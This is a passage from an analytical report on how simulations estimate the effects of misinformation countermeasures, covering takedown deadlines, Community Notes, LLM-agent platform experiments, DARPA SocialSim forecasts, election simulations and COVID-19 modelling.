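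By the formula above, it would avoid none, since 24 hours is more than 100 half-lives for both topics. Schneider and Rizoiu get a different answer because they assume that interest fades more and more slowly. In their model, the share of direct reactions still to come after a time $\Delta$ is

$$\left(\frac{c}{c+\Delta}\right)^{\theta}$$

They set $c$ to 30 seconds and estimated $\theta$ from the data. With these values, 14% of the reactions to the median #climatescam post come after the first day, and the entire benefit of the deadline comes from these later reactions.

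There may be fewer latecomers than the model assumes. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook around the time of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A slow policy change probably delayed the removal of 995 posts by several days, and removing them then prevented less than 1% of their engagement. With Facebook's half-life of 105 minutes and the same 30 seconds, Schneider and Rizoiu's formula would put about 30% of direct reactions after that point. The comparison is rough because Schneider and Rizoiu chose the 30 seconds for Twitter, but the gap between 30% and less than 1% is very large.

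Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, point out that the Act only requires platforms to act "in a timely manner" and remove illegal content "expeditiously". It doesn't set a 24-hour deadline, though earlier German and Austrian laws did for obviously illegal posts.

Truong and colleagues also estimated how long illegal posts stayed up in 2024, using a database in which platforms report their removals. The average was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. About 92% of the YouTube cases were copyright violations, while hate speech on YouTube stayed up for an average of 12 days. In their simulation of 10,006 accounts, an average delay of one day cut the reach of illegal posts by about 60%, and delays beyond 46 days made removal practically useless.

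Truong and colleagues' 60% cut is far larger than Schneider and Rizoiu's 13% to 29%, probably in part because the two teams simulate removal differently. Truong and colleagues draw removal times at random, so when the average is one day, a third of the posts are gone within ten hours. Their program also deletes all copies of a post at once, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu let each copy stay up for its own 24 hours.

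A real deadline could achieve less than either simulation suggests, because the countdown starts only when someone reports the post. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms already say their median response time is under 24 hours after a notification. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone reports the post, and a deadline can't shorten that delay.

### Combining weak measures

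Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, asked whether several modest measures could add up to a large effect. They used about 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation about the 2020 US election. Their model treats sharing as a simple contagion and predicts the number of posts $y_t$ in each five-minute step:

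$$\mathbb{E}[y_t] = \exp(\alpha + \beta v_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = \delta e^{-\lambda t}\, v_{t-1} + \log F_{t-1}$$

Here $v$ is the topic's "virality", or how visible it is, and $F_{t-1}$ is the combined number of followers of everyone who posted in the previous step. The other parameters set the baseline rate of posting ($\alpha$), the effect of virality ($\beta$) and how quickly virality fades ($\delta$ and $\lambda$). The researchers fitted these parameters to each burst separately, then changed the model to represent each measure.

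| Measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| "Circuit breaker": reduce virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three incidents | 12.7% |
| Modest package of all the measures | 53.3% |

A circuit breaker slows a trending topic without deleting anything, for example by no longer recommending it. The 10% circuit breaker looks surprisingly powerful because the 10% applies to a sum of logarithms. Reducing $v$ by 10% has at least as strong an effect as raising every audience to the power of 0.9, which turns a million followers into about 250,000, whereas the 10% nudge only turns them into 900,000. A platform that reduced recommendations by 10% shouldn't expect anything like the 45.3%.

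The modest package applies the circuit breaker to only 5% of content and removes a fifth of that, so these two measures can account for a reduction of only about 5% on average. Nearly all of the 53.3% reduction must come from the nudge and the account bans. The result depends heavily on whether a nudge that worked in experiments would keep working on millions of people who see it regularly. It is also unclear how much the bans contribute. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that removing 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by early 2021 cuts posts by 30%, but they give an interval of 10% to 23%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

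The researchers validated the model only within their own dataset. Without any intervention, it produced 10.8 million posts, close to the real 10.4 million. But they had left out bursts that the model fitted badly, and each run drew its follower counts from the accounts that had really posted at that moment. This validation also didn't test the simulated measures. The researchers say the best test would be for Twitter to adopt the measures in some places and not others.

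### Community Notes in simulations and in the field

Community Notes on X is easier to study because X publishes its data. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. A note became visible on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had spread similarly until then but never got a visible note. The notes reduced reposts after they appeared by 46.1%, but total reposts by only 11.6%, because about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the notes appeared.

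The table shows how this depends on speed. Its second column can be calculated from the other two, since the total reduction is the later reduction multiplied by the share of reposts still to come.

| Time until the note appeared | Reposts still to come | Reduction in those | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
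| Over 47 hours | 1–2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The four groups of posts may differ in other ways too, but the pattern is what a model with delayed intervention would predict. The last row is also evidence against the late reactions in Schneider and Rizoiu's model. For the median posts in their two topics, their formula predicts that 12% to 17% of direct reactions come after 47 hours.

These data allow a rare check of the step from individual to collective effects. Slaughter and colleagues cite a randomized test by X in which notes made people 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. By the cascade formula, a 30% drop in everyone's sharing would reduce later reposts by 46% if R were about 0.5. Nobody measured R in these cascades, so this shows only that the individual and collective results are compatible. Still, the notes clearly reduced reposting, the opposite of the effect that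 warning labels had on hateful posts in the Bluesky simulation.

Notes also shortened the chains of reposts by more than the drop in total reposts would explain. People far from the original author seem to react more strongly to a note than the author's followers do. A model that lowers everyone's sharing by the same percentage could therefore get the total number of reposts right but produce chains that are too long.

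The overall effect is smaller still because most of the posts didn't get a visible note. If all the posts had been equally popular, cutting reposts by 11.6% on the 17% that did get one would have reduced total reposts by about 2%. An effect that small would be hard to detect, which may be why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that introducing the system reduced engagement with misleading posts. Coverage was even lower during two hurricanes in 2024, when only 10% of a sample of popular false claims got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*.

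Simulations have covered separate parts of this process. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) used X's data to simulate 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, and showed that biased raters can manipulate Community Notes. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* simulated labels and obstacles to sharing, applied after different delays, and measured exposure among the users most likely to believe false articles.

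A simulation of the whole process would need to include how long notes take to appear and how many never do. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours until it got a verdict. It also found that 87.9% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. A simulation that gave every misleading post an immediate note with the measured 46% effect would overstate the overall reduction more than twentyfold.

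### Six reforms on a simulated platform

Some reforms aim to change the platform itself instead of stopping particular posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six of them on a simulated platform with 500 users. The users were agents running on GPT-4o mini, with personas based on an American election survey, and they could post, repost and follow each other. Each agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from accounts it didn't follow.

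Without any reform, 92% of the follow links between partisans stayed within one party. Attention was also very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts (0 means that every user or post gets the same amount, and 1 means that one gets everything). Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

| Reform | What improved | What got worse |
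|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | Gini fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts | Partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention became somewhat more equal | Little |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little | Little |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links across parties rose from 8% to 13%, and partisan users lost much of their advantage | Attention became more unequal |
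| Hide follower and repost counts | Little | Little |
| Hide biographies | Little | Attention became slightly more unequal |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic structure of social media and not mainly from its algorithms, because the problems appeared even without a recommendation algorithm. But the unreformed platform did have a simple recommendation algorithm, which filled half of every feed with popular posts. Replacing it with chronological order greatly reduced the inequality, which suggests that the algorithm was a major cause of that problem. Their conclusion is more convincing for the split between parties, which chronological order didn't reduce.

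The gain in links across parties is also less certain than it looks from the averages, because one of the five runs without any reform reached 13% too.

The researchers checked that the unreformed platform showed the same broad patterns as real ones, and that two other language models produced similar results. They didn't compare any of the reforms with a human trial. Earlier research they cite found that chronological feeds often reduced engagement, but their agents posted, reposted and followed about as much as before. The simulation couldn't reproduce people losing interest and leaving, because the program picked an agent at random at every step, regardless of the quality of the feed.

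They call their results upper bounds because they tested extreme versions of the reforms, but this holds only if the agents reacted at least as strongly as people would. If real users are more willing than the GPT-4o mini agents to follow someone from the other party, the real effect could be larger.

### Moving news up the feed

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) simulated interventions meant to increase engagement with reliable news, and compared one of them with a human experiment. They ran 13,835 GPT-4o mini agents on OASIS, giving each only a name, age, gender and education level. At each of 20 steps, an agent saw a feed of 40 real tweets and could like, comment on or repost them, or follow their authors.

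| Feed | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added, apparently posted by celebrities | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 40.8% |

The comparison with people covers only the added news. In a field experiment on YouTube, Yu and colleagues raised the share of news in people's recommendations by 12.0 percentage points, and the share of news in what they watched rose by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points for each point of added exposure. In the simulation, the ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

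This apparent agreement is weak evidence that the agents are realistic, because an agent that picked posts at random would also be roughly right. It would score 1.00, since its engagement would rise exactly in line with exposure. The comparison also matches watching videos against liking and reposting tweets, and it can't validate the other two interventions, which work in different ways.

Nobody has checked the 40.8% against human behaviour, and it probably results more from how language models read than from the news itself. In the unchanged feeds, 70% of engagement went to the first three posts, and a post in first place got the same engagement whether or not it was news. If the top three places shared that 70% equally, two of them would get about 47%, so position alone could explain the whole effect.

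People also engage more with posts at the top, but they scroll through a feed, while the agents received all 40 posts in a single prompt. Li and colleagues warn about this difference and suggest separating a post's rank from its place in the prompt. A platform could reasonably use the study's ranking of interventions to decide which to test first, but not to predict how much news people would read.

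### Regulators and governments as agents

In all these simulations, the response follows a fixed plan, but regulators and companies react to each other. Game models represent this by giving each player a choice and a payoff. Suppose each AI developer can either spend €2 million on safeguards against manipulation or skip them and pay a €10 million fine if the regulator inspects it. Skipping them is cheaper if the chance of an inspection is below 20%. An inspection costs the regulator €1 million, and catching a violation is worth €4 million to it in avoided harm, so inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 25% of developers skip the safeguards. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when 25% of developers skip the safeguards and the regulator inspects 20% of developers.

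If the government doubles the fine, the regulator ends up inspecting only 10% of developers, and 25% still skip the safeguards. If every developer complied, inspections would no longer be worth their cost, so the regulator would cut back and some developers would start skipping the safeguards again. A model with a fixed inspection rate would leave out this response and predict that every developer complies. Cheaper inspections would reduce violations, but the higher fine only saves the regulator money.

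A model can also include users as a third player. If a safe chatbot is worth €1 to them and a manipulative one costs them €2, they will stop using chatbots once more than a third of developers skip the safeguards. The risk of losing customers gives developers another reason to comply. But users would have to notice the manipulation, which is doubtful if it is covert.

These numbers are made up, and modellers often have little data on the real payoffs. A regulator may also not know how many companies are breaking the rules, and may take years to adjust its inspections. Such models are useful for identifying which incentives could matter, but not for predicting how many developers will comply.

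A language model can play the official instead. Each round, it gets a description of the situation (complaints, polls and a draft law, say) and chooses a policy, so the modeller doesn't need to invent payoffs. But such agents are harder to validate than simulated voters, which researchers can compare with hundreds of real ones. A country may have only one regulator, which makes a few major decisions a year. Data leakage is also a problem, because the model's training data probably covers the famous decisions, and collecting enough newer ones for a fair test could take years.

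### When people adapt to the policy

The doubled fine is an example of a general problem. Parameters estimated under one policy describe how people behaved under that policy, but people may behave differently under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who raised it in 1976 against the use of forecasting models to compare economic policies. Epidemic modellers face the same problem, since people change their behaviour during lockdowns.

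On X, for instance, notes affect the people who write posts as well as those who read them. University of Rochester researchers compared posts whose notes fell just above and just below the cut-off for becoming public, and found that a public note made writers 32% more likely to delete the post. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* puts the increase at 94.3%. A model in which notes only lower readers' chance of sharing would leave out this benefit.

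Truong and colleagues warn that strict deadlines with fines could lead platforms to delete legal posts to be safe. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with such deadlines because of the threat to free expression. The simulation by Truong and colleagues leaves out this risk. Its moderators never delete a legal post by mistake, so faster removal can only look better.

The people behind a campaign have the strongest reason to adapt. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention tactics such as using screenshots, linking to other sites, and promoting disposable accounts from large ones. Language models also make it easy to reword a message and post it again. In the earlier Twitter example, removal after an hour cut the expected cascade from 10 shares to 3.9. If the campaign responds by posting three different versions, the expected total rises to 11.6, but a simulation that keeps the original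 number of posts would still show the policy succeeding.

The institutions also change. AI accounts have been writing Community Notes since late 2025 (R Street Institute, *AI Writers on Community Notes*), and X added AI-assisted "Collaborative Notes" in February 2026 (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). The delays and coverage measured in 2023 may therefore no longer apply. If AI-written notes appear much sooner, they could prevent more reposts, unless the human raters can't keep up.

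Modellers can estimate some of these reactions from past policy changes, as the Rochester researchers did with the cut-off for notes. For an untried policy, they can simulate several plausible reactions and check whether the same policy performs best under each. If fast removal beats labelling only when campaigns don't repost, a platform needs to know that before choosing between them.

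## Forecasts by social simulations and how they turned out

Most of the simulations described so far reproduced events whose outcome the researchers already knew. TeleTwin's makers tested it on a war they had not fitted it to, but that war had already ended.

To test a forecast fairly, researchers have to fix three things before the event: the forecast, the measure that will score it and a simple baseline for it to beat. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) points out that many studies that seem to predict how far a post will spread make their forecasts only after watching it spread for a while, which the paper calls "peeking". Posts that do well in the first hour usually go on to do well, and a platform could use this to decide which posts to review. But a regulator who wants to know whether stories from an unreleased chatbot will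 spread has no early data to use.

The measure matters because a poor forecast can get a good score. Suppose a topic attracts 0, 0, 12 and 0 posts in four consecutive hours. One forecast predicts three posts every hour, and another predicts the burst of 12 an hour late. The first has the lower root-mean-square error, 5.2 against 8.5, even though it misses the burst. Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries*, found this problem with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent values. ARIMA had the lowest error on this measure in 23 of 30 cases, although its forecasts were often unrealistically smooth or regular. If researchers pick the measure after seeing the results, they can often find one that favours their model.

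### A month on GitHub

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran tests of this kind in a programme called SocialSim. Several teams received the same data, simulated a later period, and had their output scored against what users really did. An early challenge covered GitHub, a site where programmers store code in "repositories" and work on it together. Teams had 30 months of records and had to predict each action in the next month, including who would take it, on which repository, and when. This meant simulating about 3 million users, 6 million repositories and 30 million actions.

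*Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher et al., 2019) describes six models that one of the winning teams compared. The simplest replayed the last two weeks of January 2018 as a forecast for February. In three others, each agent stood for one user and drew its actions at random from that user's record. If 60% of a user's past actions were adding code to repository A and 40% were commenting on repository B, the agent kept doing both in those proportions, at the user's usual rate. The fifth model used everyone's activity to estimate which repositories a user was likely to turn to, and the sixth relied mainly on general patterns, such as how often people return to a repository.

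*The DARPA SocialSim Challenge* (Blythe, Ferrara and colleagues, 2019) gives the scores for two of the measures. "Issues" are bug reports and requests. An R² of 1 means the model explained all the variation between repositories, and 0 means it did no better than predicting the same average for every repository.

| Model | Error in daily contributors to a repository | R² for issues per repository |
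|---|---|---|
| Replay of the previous two weeks | 10.1 | 0.03 |
| General patterns | 12.3 | 0.05 |
| Inferred links to repositories | 10.1 | 0.58 |
| Own past, plus repositories popular with neighbours | 15.4 | 0.74 |
| Own past, action and repository drawn separately | 16.1 | 0.74 |
| Own past, action and repository drawn together | 13.9 | 0.75 |

The agents that drew on their own past were broadly the best across more than a dozen measures, though no model was best on all of them. These agents predicted issues far better than the replay did. But the replay had the lowest error for daily contributors, and it also did well at predicting the 500 most popular repositories, of which about 30% change each month.

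Blythe and colleagues say these agents succeeded because each had its own record and because people on GitHub change their habits slowly. Even so, older data made the forecasts worse. Most of the models did best with about one month of data, and the team trained them on only about six weeks of the 30 months.

The team also found that simulating a sample of tens or hundreds of thousands of users gave inconsistent and often misleading results. A large population was useful here because each agent added its own measured behaviour. In OASIS, most of the million agents had invented personas, and all of them shared one language model. The simulation also needed far less computing than OASIS, running the whole month on a single computer in about 20 minutes.

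The best agents mostly extrapolated users' past habits. They could not respond to a persuasive message, because their rules did not depend on what anyone wrote. They also had no history for new users, who accounted for almost 20% of recent activity. Such a model can forecast an ordinary month and still be useless for estimating what a new kind of chatbot would do.

### Twitter and Reddit

A later challenge added Twitter and Reddit, and teams had to predict how web links and news of software vulnerabilities and malware would spread within and between the three platforms. *Massive Cross-Platform Simulations of Online Social Networks* (Murić, Tregubov and colleagues, 2020) describes the entry of a team that included several of the same researchers. The main training data ended in August 2017. The teams did not know the dates of the test period until the day of the challenge, when they received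 two more weeks of data from just before it. They then had to simulate the next six weeks, with about 200,000 users and 500,000 tweets and posts.

Users' past habits were less useful for prediction on these platforms. GitHub repositories can last for years, so a user's record often shows which ones they will work on next month. Most Twitter discussions last about two days, so next month's will mostly be new, and the agents had to generalize from the kinds of post a user had responded to before.

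Murić and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate whether a given user would respond to a given post. The Reddit classifier used about 200 features, such as how closely a post's keywords matched the user's past interests. Agents could see only recent posts. The researchers also added bursts of activity, copied from the training data, in which many agents came online at once.

*Large-scale agent-based simulations of online social networks* (2022), a longer account of the same work, lists each version's errors, and the table shows some of them.

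| Measure | Shuffled replay | Past frequencies | Learned behaviour | Bursts | Learned behaviour and bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, correlation between platforms | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Audiences, correlation between platforms | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Lifetimes, correlation between platforms | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Speeds, correlation between platforms | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
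| Length of bursts | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Number of bursts | 36 | 18 | 14 | 19 | 42 |

The team reports that its approach beat all the other participants on a broad range of measures. Its best model overall combined learned behaviour with bursts. In the first three rows, agents with learned behaviour alone did worse than agents that made each decision as often as it appeared in the training data.

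The first four rows compare only correlations between platforms, such as whether a topic shared a lot on Twitter is also shared a lot on Reddit at the same time. A simulation could match these correlations while producing half the real number of shares on both platforms.

The replay was also easier to beat in this round because the researchers shuffled its events, which destroys the timing that several of the measures test. The GitHub replay had kept events in their original order. The past-frequency agents are a fairer comparison. Even the shuffled replay had the lowest error on two of the five measures of bursts, while the winning combination was the worst of all at predicting the number of bursts. Murić and colleagues concluded that bursts are hard to predict without signals from outside the platform.

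Another team tried to build agents from theories of emotion, limited rationality and social ties. The project received a $6.2 million award, according to the University of Central Florida's *DARPA SocialSim* page. *Deep Agent* (Garibay, Oghaz and colleagues, 2020) explains that some versions took 90% of their simulated interactions from a sample of historical data. If such a version forecasts well, that may be mostly because of the historical data rather than the theories.

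### Replaying last week

A plain replay of past events in their original order is a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. DARPA used one to score the forecasts from Ng and colleagues' team. Ng and colleagues later compared it with standard statistical methods, including ARIMA and the Hawkes process, in which every post temporarily raises the chance of further posts. They used Twitter and YouTube posts on three subjects and forecast a week of activity hour by hour. The table shows the error in the forecast total of Twitter posts for the week.

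| Subject | Replay of previous week | ARIMA | Hawkes process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-built transport and energy projects in Pakistan | 0.6% | 271% | 76% |
| Chinese investment in East Africa | 44% | 33% | 39% |
| Political crisis in Venezuela | 68% | 36% | 75% |

The replay did best on average across all the datasets and six measures. Its total for Pakistan was nearly perfect, but it made large errors in timing. Its hourly error averaged 85%, on a scale where the worst possible is 200%.

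The replay did badly on Venezuela because the test week in February 2019 included the arrival of humanitarian aid, which led to violent standoffs between protesters and soldiers. Replaying the previous week's posts could not reproduce the reaction. *Social-Media Activity Forecasting with Exogenous Information Signals* (2021), also part of SocialSim, added news reports, Reddit activity and records of armed conflict to the model's inputs. It found that past activity was necessary for predicting the amount of daily activity but not sufficient for forecasting the peaks.

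An AI influence campaign would be an outside event of this kind, and it would probably be designed to cause a peak. So even if a model has forecast twenty quiet weeks well, it may not be able to forecast the week of a campaign.

### How much anyone could predict

Better models and data would reduce these errors, but some would remain because small early accidents can decide what becomes popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed this with an online music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In two experiments with 14,341 participants in total, people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded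 each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of people, yet different songs became hits. The songs that people liked most when choosing independently rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the second experiment, the researchers made other people's choices more prominent by ranking the songs by downloads, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

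Because every world started from the same conditions, even someone who knew everything about the songs and the participants could not have predicted the hits in a particular world. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and the media add to it. A simulation of one rumour should therefore produce a range of outcomes. The real rumour spreads only once, so researchers can't tell from that case whether the range was right. They have to compare simulations of many rumours with what happened and see how often the real outcome falls within the simulated range.

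Martin and colleagues estimated how much of a Twitter cascade's size can be predicted before it starts. They used 852 million tweets with links from February 2015, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. The best model explained 42% of the variation in size, or 48% when they included only tweets with complete information. One feature, the average number of retweets the user had received before, did almost as well as all the features together.

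Content features, including the topic, the website and even the past success of the same link, explained less than 5% of the variation. Wording may still matter, because the models did not use the wording of the tweet and represented the linked page mainly by its title, source and category. A language model that assessed the argument might predict better. But the result suggests that an influence campaign's reach would depend heavily on which accounts post its messages.

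The researchers then simulated simple contagions on an artificial network of 7 million users to see how well a perfect forecaster could do. If every message had the same reproduction number R, between 0.2 and 0.3, a forecaster who knew R and which user posted each message first could explain 93% of the variation in cascade size. When R varied by just 15% around an average of 0.2, the figure fell to 60%, even though the forecaster still knew each message's R exactly. Messages with a higher R start larger cascades, whose size depends more on luck.

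Imperfect knowledge lowers the limit further. When every message had an R of 0.3, raising the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of R from 20% to 30% cut the explained variation from 80% to less than 60%. The exact figures depend on a simplified network without complex contagion or a feed algorithm, but any realistic model would have both sources of error.

Totals are much easier to predict than single cascades. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades but was almost exactly right on average. The branching process described earlier shows why. If the number of further shares follows a Poisson distribution with an average of R, the standard deviation of the cascade's size is

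$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{(1-R)^3}}$$

With R at 0.9, the average size is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so a forecast of one story's size is nearly worthless. For 10,000 independent stories, the expected total is 100,000 and the standard deviation is 3,000, or 3% of that total.

But averaging removes only the randomness of single cascades, not an error in R that affects all of them. If the true R is 5% higher than the modeller thinks, the total nearly doubles, just as the expected size of a single cascade does. Errors in R therefore matter more than randomness when estimating the yearly effect of AI-made misinformation. Randomness still matters for a single story that could decide an election, because there are no other cascades to average over.

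### Forecasts of the economy

Agent-based models have done better in economics. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated Austria with millions of agents, including its households and firms. They compared the model's forecasts of quantities such as economic growth with those of two standard kinds of model. One extrapolates from how several economic variables have moved together in the past, and the other, which many central banks use, assumes that households and firms plan ahead. The agent-based model was competitive with both on data not used to fit it. The researchers made these forecasts after the outcomes were known, which is a weaker test than publishing them in advance.

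A related model passed a stricter test. In May 2020, Anton Pichler and colleagues published a forecast from a model that simulates industries and the supplies they buy from one another. It predicted that the British economy would shrink by 21.5% in the second quarter, compared with the end of 2019. The actual fall was 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast about 30%, and the median of other forecasts was about 17%. One success could be luck, but this forecast was published before the result was known and had serious competitors.

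Published data and accounting rules limit how far these simulated economies can stray from the real one. Statistical offices measure how much steel carmakers buy and how much households spend on food, and every purchase by one agent has to be a sale by another. Models of persuasion lack both constraints, because no statistical office publishes data on who persuades whom, and opinions don't have to balance the way purchases and sales do.

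### Elections forecast by simulated voters

Elections are a clear test of simulated voters because they have a known date, an official result and polls as a strong baseline. In *United in Diversity?* (2024), Leah von der Heyde and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on that year's European Parliament elections. They gave the model anonymized descriptions of individual Europeans, asked it to predict how each would vote, and compared the weighted totals with the results. The predictions largely failed, and their accuracy varied between countries and languages.

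The predictions improved only with detailed information about a person's political attitudes. This makes the method less useful, because a researcher who has that information has usually surveyed the person already and could have asked how they planned to vote. To be worth using, the simulated voters would have to predict votes better than that answer does, or nearly as well at a much lower cost.

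Aaru, an American start-up that sells polls of simulated people, has said that its voters came within 371 votes of the result of a Democratic primary in New York in 2024. Before that year's presidential election, its simulation had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead, as many ordinary polls did, but Donald Trump won a close race. Two forecasts are too few to show whether the method is better or worse than polling. To judge the company's accuracy, outsiders would need to see all its forecasts, published before the results, and compare them with the polls available on the same day.

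Forecasting elections accurately would not validate a simulation of AI persuasion. Party loyalty and past votes predict most votes, so a model can forecast the result well without representing how anyone changes their mind. Asking each simulated voter separately also leaves out the conversations between voters through which a chatbot's influence would spread. A more relevant test would be to forecast how the answers of voters who had used a persuasive chatbot would differ from those of a randomly chosen control group, before anyone had counted the answers.

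## What COVID-19 modelling showed about simulation and policy

The best-known case of a simulation influencing national policy is from March 2020, when Britain was deciding how to respond to COVID-19 and a team at Imperial College London projected how many people would die under different policies. Epidemic models resemble models of sharing because in both, people pass something on to their contacts and the total depends heavily on the reproduction number R. But epidemic modellers could check their output against new deaths every week, so their record shows what such models can do under much better conditions.

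### How Imperial College built Report 9

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted an agent-based model built to plan for pandemic influenza. The model, whose code is better known as CovidSim, used census data to place simulated people in households across Great Britain and assigned them to schools and workplaces of realistic size. In the model, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

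The main disease parameters came from real outbreaks. The researchers estimated from early growth in Wuhan that each case infected 2.4 others when nobody took precautions, a value of R called R0. From Chinese data, adjusted for Britain's older population, they estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. The assumptions about behaviour were less certain. For instance, the researchers assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate, and that general social distancing would cut community contacts by 75%. They then adjusted the arrival of infections from abroad until simulated deaths matched the real total on 14 March.

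The table shows the results for an R0 of 2.4. In the last two rows, which cover two years, distancing and closures began whenever weekly new critical care cases passed a set threshold (between 60 and 400) and stopped when they fell to a quarter of that threshold.

| Policy | Projected deaths | Peak need for critical care beds, relative to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times |
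| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by everyone | 85,000–98,000 | About 2 times |
| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700–39,000 | 0.2 to 1 times |

The first figure can be reproduced almost without a simulation. If everyone mixed with everyone, a standard equation gives 88% infected at an R0 of 2.4. If 0.9% of them died, that would be about 510,000 deaths in a population of 65 million. The exact match is partly a coincidence, since 81% caught the virus in the simulation. Uncertainty in the death rate alone would give a range of about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

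Ferguson and colleagues needed the simulated households and schools to compare policies. This comparison was more robust, since the policies' relative effectiveness barely changed when the team varied R0 between 2.0 and 2.6 and the death rate between 0.25% and 1%.

### Projections, forecasts and the British decision

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen under stated assumptions. Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths in Britain was a projection that assumed neither the government nor the public would react, an assumption the report called unlikely. Britain did react, so its lower death toll doesn't show whether the projection was right.

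The low figures were conditional too. The estimate of 8,700 deaths was for a scenario in which case isolation and household quarantine stayed in force from late March, and distancing and closures took effect each time critical care cases passed 60 a week. As a forecast, it would have been far too low, since the official inquiry's later figures imply about 48,000 deaths in England alone by July 2020.

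Report 9's influence on the government is hard to isolate. The report states that its results had informed policy in the preceding weeks, so ministers' advisers knew much of it before publication. The team's slides for SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group (*Intervention Strategies*), called for measures within two weeks, or three at most. A week earlier, Steven Riley, also at Imperial, had urged the government to abandon its milder approach, in a paper leaked to Channel 4 News (*UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier*, 2020). The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March, the day Report 9 came out, and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

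New data also contributed to the change in advice. Ferguson and colleagues said they had concluded only in the previous few days that milder measures would overwhelm hospitals. Experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimated need for critical care, and the health service had become more certain about how many beds it could add. With the old hospital figures, the same simulation would have provided weaker support for lockdown.

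### Which inputs drove CovidSim

*The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested how much CovidSim's results depended on inputs that nobody knew exactly. The code has 940 parameters, but many, such as those for vaccination, were not used to simulate COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers explored 60 parameters and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each a range of plausible values and ran thousands of simulations of two scenarios from Report 9.

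Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the effect of social distancing on contacts, the delay before case isolation started, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The first two concern control measures and behaviour rather than the virus.

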